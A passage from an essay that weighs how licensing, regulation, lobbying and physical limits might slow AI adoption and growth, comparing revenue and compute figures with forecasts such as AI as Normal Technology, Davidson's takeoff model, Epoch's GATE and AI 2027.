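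### Would blocked uses really cost 30 percent?

The 30 percent is an assumption, and for now it looks high. In August 2026, according to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion. If vetoes had cost them 30 percent of the revenue they would otherwise have earned, the blocked uses would be worth another $45 billion a year. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo had revenue of about $1.5 billion a year in the third quarter. Much of the recent growth, You and Bye suggest, came from agents that write software, work that needs no license or insurer's approval.

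The loss from vetoes may be small now but grow as AI becomes able to do the valuable work that vetoes reserve for humans. A system that could practice medicine unsupervised, for example, would presumably earn far more than today's AI scribes and scan readers.

Even a large loss of current sales would not immediately reduce the number of computers, since companies can borrow against future sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, under a plan the company announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders do care about the company's prospects. They charged 5.75 percent on $24 billion that the chip supplier Broadcom largely guarantees, and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion with no guarantee and a lower priority for repayment. If vetoes worried lenders enough that they charged 8.5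 percent on the larger sum too, interest would rise by $660 million a year. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the extra interest would add less than 2 percent to that bill and do much less harm than a refusal to lend.

The effect could be softened further because Google and Meta can pay for AI research from their advertising profits. Chips have also been scarce, and Epoch reports that rental prices rose by about 30 percent during the first months of 2026. If vetoes removed some customers, the computers that would have served them could run experiments instead, and competition for rented chips would ease. Blocking a popular use of AI might therefore even leave more computing power for research in the short run.

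The link between adoption and research should become tighter toward the end of the decade. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Epoch calculates that if they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling each year would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 percent of today's world output.

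Epoch thinks spending could rise like that only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. An economy full of weak links might not produce enough extra income to pay for the next round of computers. Vetoes that had barely affected AI research in 2026 could then slow its growth. Research would continue, because companies could still improve their algorithms and train new models on the chips they had.

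### Data from use and physical experiments

Adoption also gives companies information about where their systems fail. Vetoes take away little of this information for general chatbots, since people already ask them legal and medical questions. But chatbot companies usually do not learn how things turned out. A service that renewed prescriptions for a million patients could find out which of them later went to the hospital, if it had access to their records. Blocking that service would slow the improvement of medical AI, but would probably do little to slow progress in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When New York keeps out a robotaxi company, the company cannot learn from Manhattan's traffic, though it can learn most of what it needs in San Francisco.

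Some research has to be done in the physical world. A drug candidate has to go through chemistry, animal studies and trials in people, and each stage needs facilities, time and usually someone's approval. Faster AI can suggest better candidates, but a trial that tracks side effects for five years still takes five years. Vetoes and physical limits therefore slow medicine, materials and robotics much more than AI research, which runs mostly on computers that AI companies already control. If progress in AI eventually required new kinds of chips or factories, the difference would shrink.

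### How the main forecasts treat friction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI adoption to be slow even where nobody can veto it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing methods, applying them in products, and spreading them through society each have their own speed limits. A company has to make a product reliable enough to sell, and its customers then have to reorganize their work. AT&T's switch to dial telephones supports their view, because it was slow even though no veto delayed it.

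Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their view of AI as a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to adopt the view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same logic, an impressive model does not refute it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) added the explicit condition that the framework holds unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, he argued, no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called AI transformative but still expected the speed of human and organizational change to limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities do. They value the stability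 that existing institutions provide but also think these institutions need serious reform.

This position is much stronger on growth than on capability. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is a reason to take Narayanan's exception seriously, but it isn't evidence of how quickly hospitals will change.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines whether AI could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to some 30 percent a year. Companies can copy AI workers as fast as they can build computers, so the workforce could grow with investment instead of population, and each increase in output would pay for more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace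 human labor, but they are less confident in this because the strength of the regulatory response remains one of the main open questions, along with physical bottlenecks.

In his 2023 model, Tom Davidson measures takeoff by what AI could do, so most vetoes affect it only indirectly. He gave about even odds that takeoff would take less than three years. In the model, investors spend more on computing power as AI becomes more useful, and AI then speeds up work on both chips and algorithms. Vetoes could slow this process by making AI less profitable, as in the 30 percent example, but they would not affect a laboratory's use of AI to improve its own algorithms.

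Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, connects the same steps to the whole economy. More computing power and better algorithms let AI take over more tasks, which raises output, and investors put part of that output into more computing power. The standard version has no licensing boards or insurers, so its very rapid growth is best understood as what could happen without their vetoes. A modeller could represent vetoes by capping the share of tasks open to AI. The cap would reduce growth through weak links, and it would also slow the supply of computers because investment depends on expected returns.

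The AI Futures Project expects the decisive events to happen inside AI companies. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then the rest of AI research, reaching superintelligence within about a year. Ordinary customers play a small part. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put that year of takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75 percent, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates back, not counting any help from AI itself.

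### Competition, lobbying and robots

Competition between countries may be the best reason to doubt that vetoes can hold down world growth. Sectors within an economy depend on each other, but a country can grow quickly even if others don't. Suppose a country with 10 percent of the world economy allows AI in every sector and grows 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows 2 percent. World growth starts below 5 percent and reaches about 17 percent by year ten, because the open country's share of the world economy keeps rising. In the earlier example, growth fell over the same ten years.

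This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, which requires only one large economy to open up. But that economy would have to open nearly all of its important sectors, or weak links would slow it too. Every country in Hartley and Kleiner's data licenses a substantial share of its workers. Competition also works slowly on veto holders, as it did in the West of England's woolen trade. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government can repeal a law to keep up with a rival but cannot order its hospitals and firms to reorganize overnight.

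Competition mostly makes it harder to impose outside limits on AI capability, as Davidson and the AI Futures Project would expect. A government that fears falling behind is unlikely to let a county board or a professional association interrupt its leading labs. But competition can also create vetoes. The American rule on renting chips is meant to slow Chinese companies, and Moonshot expects that it will.

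Lobbying by AI companies is harder to assess. A handful of AI companies fits Olson's description of a small group with a lot at stake even better than a union does. They have an advantage when they only need to stop a new law, as with New York's chatbot bill, but have done worse when they need one passed, as with robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois. Voters can also outweigh a lobby when they care about an issue, as they did in local ballot measures on data centers. GATE's growth path would require far more political success than AI companies have had so far. Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts require less political success because few laws restrict what happens inside a laboratory.

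In *AI 2027*, governments create special economic zones where AI can build robot factories with little red tape. A government might do this if it believed it was in a race, but the politics of 2026 do not clearly favor it. Local moratoriums on data centers suggest that many people would object, though the moratoriums have delayed few projects so far. The scenario may therefore be roughly right about construction even if it is wrong about public opinion.

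The limits of robots and laboratories slow growth with or without vetoes. If no machine can rewire an old house, a law that reserves the job for licensed electricians prevents no automation. This is a case of Tsebelis's absorption, with the physical limit as the stricter veto player. The law begins to matter once a robot can do the work. Vetoes on physical work could therefore seem harmless for years and then quite suddenly start to block automation, at about the time the growth forecasts of Erdil, Besiroglu and GATE would otherwise start to come true. Until then, the lack of robots counts against those forecasts and supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It matters less to Davidson's measure, which covers only cognitive work, and to the first part of *AI 2027*, in which AI improves its own software.

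### Did forecasters overrate friction?

Forecasts from the past 18 months offer a partial test. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares them with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

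| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
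| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Benchmark results are almost no evidence of how much friction slows adoption, because a model can take a mathematics test without a license, a customer or an insurer. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but Todd writes that it seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The survey forecast was wrong about what AI can do. Todd gives similar reasons for his own wrong forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he underestimated how quickly steady progress shows up in test scores.

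Revenue is more informative, because customers have to adopt a product before they pay for it. But it depends on both how useful AI is and how freely people can use it, and the total alone isn't enough to separate the two. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to be worth $150 billion a year to customers and friction to block 40 percent of this, leaving $90 billion. If revenue comes in at $100 billion, friction may have blocked only a third, or it may have blocked 40 percent as expected while AI turned out to be worth $167 billion.

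You and Bye note that revenue can grow because models improve or because existing models reach more people, and that growth from the second source slows once most likely customers have signed up. Rapid growth in 2026 fits either explanation. It does show that vetoes have not stopped AI from becoming a very large business, though most of that business seems to be in work that few vetoes cover.

The share of work tasks done with AI is the closest thing in Todd's review to a direct measure of adoption. It was more than 40 percent above what most forecasters expected, which is some evidence that they overestimated friction. But the result was within Todd's own range, and better models could explain the difference just as well. The figure also does not separate licensed from unlicensed work.

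The forecasters were right about GDP and employment, where friction should matter most, but that doesn't prove that vetoes caused the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $100 billion a year, only about one-thousandth of the world economy, and new technologies usually take years to affect national statistics. Both Charles Jones and the people who expect explosive growth could have predicted ordinary GDP and employment figures for 2026.

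A better test would ask forecasters, for example, when AI will renew prescriptions as safely as physicians do and when it will handle a tenth of American renewals without a physician's review. If AI met the safety standard on time but its use came later than predicted, forecasters would have underrated friction. If use followed within a year or two, they would probably have overrated it.
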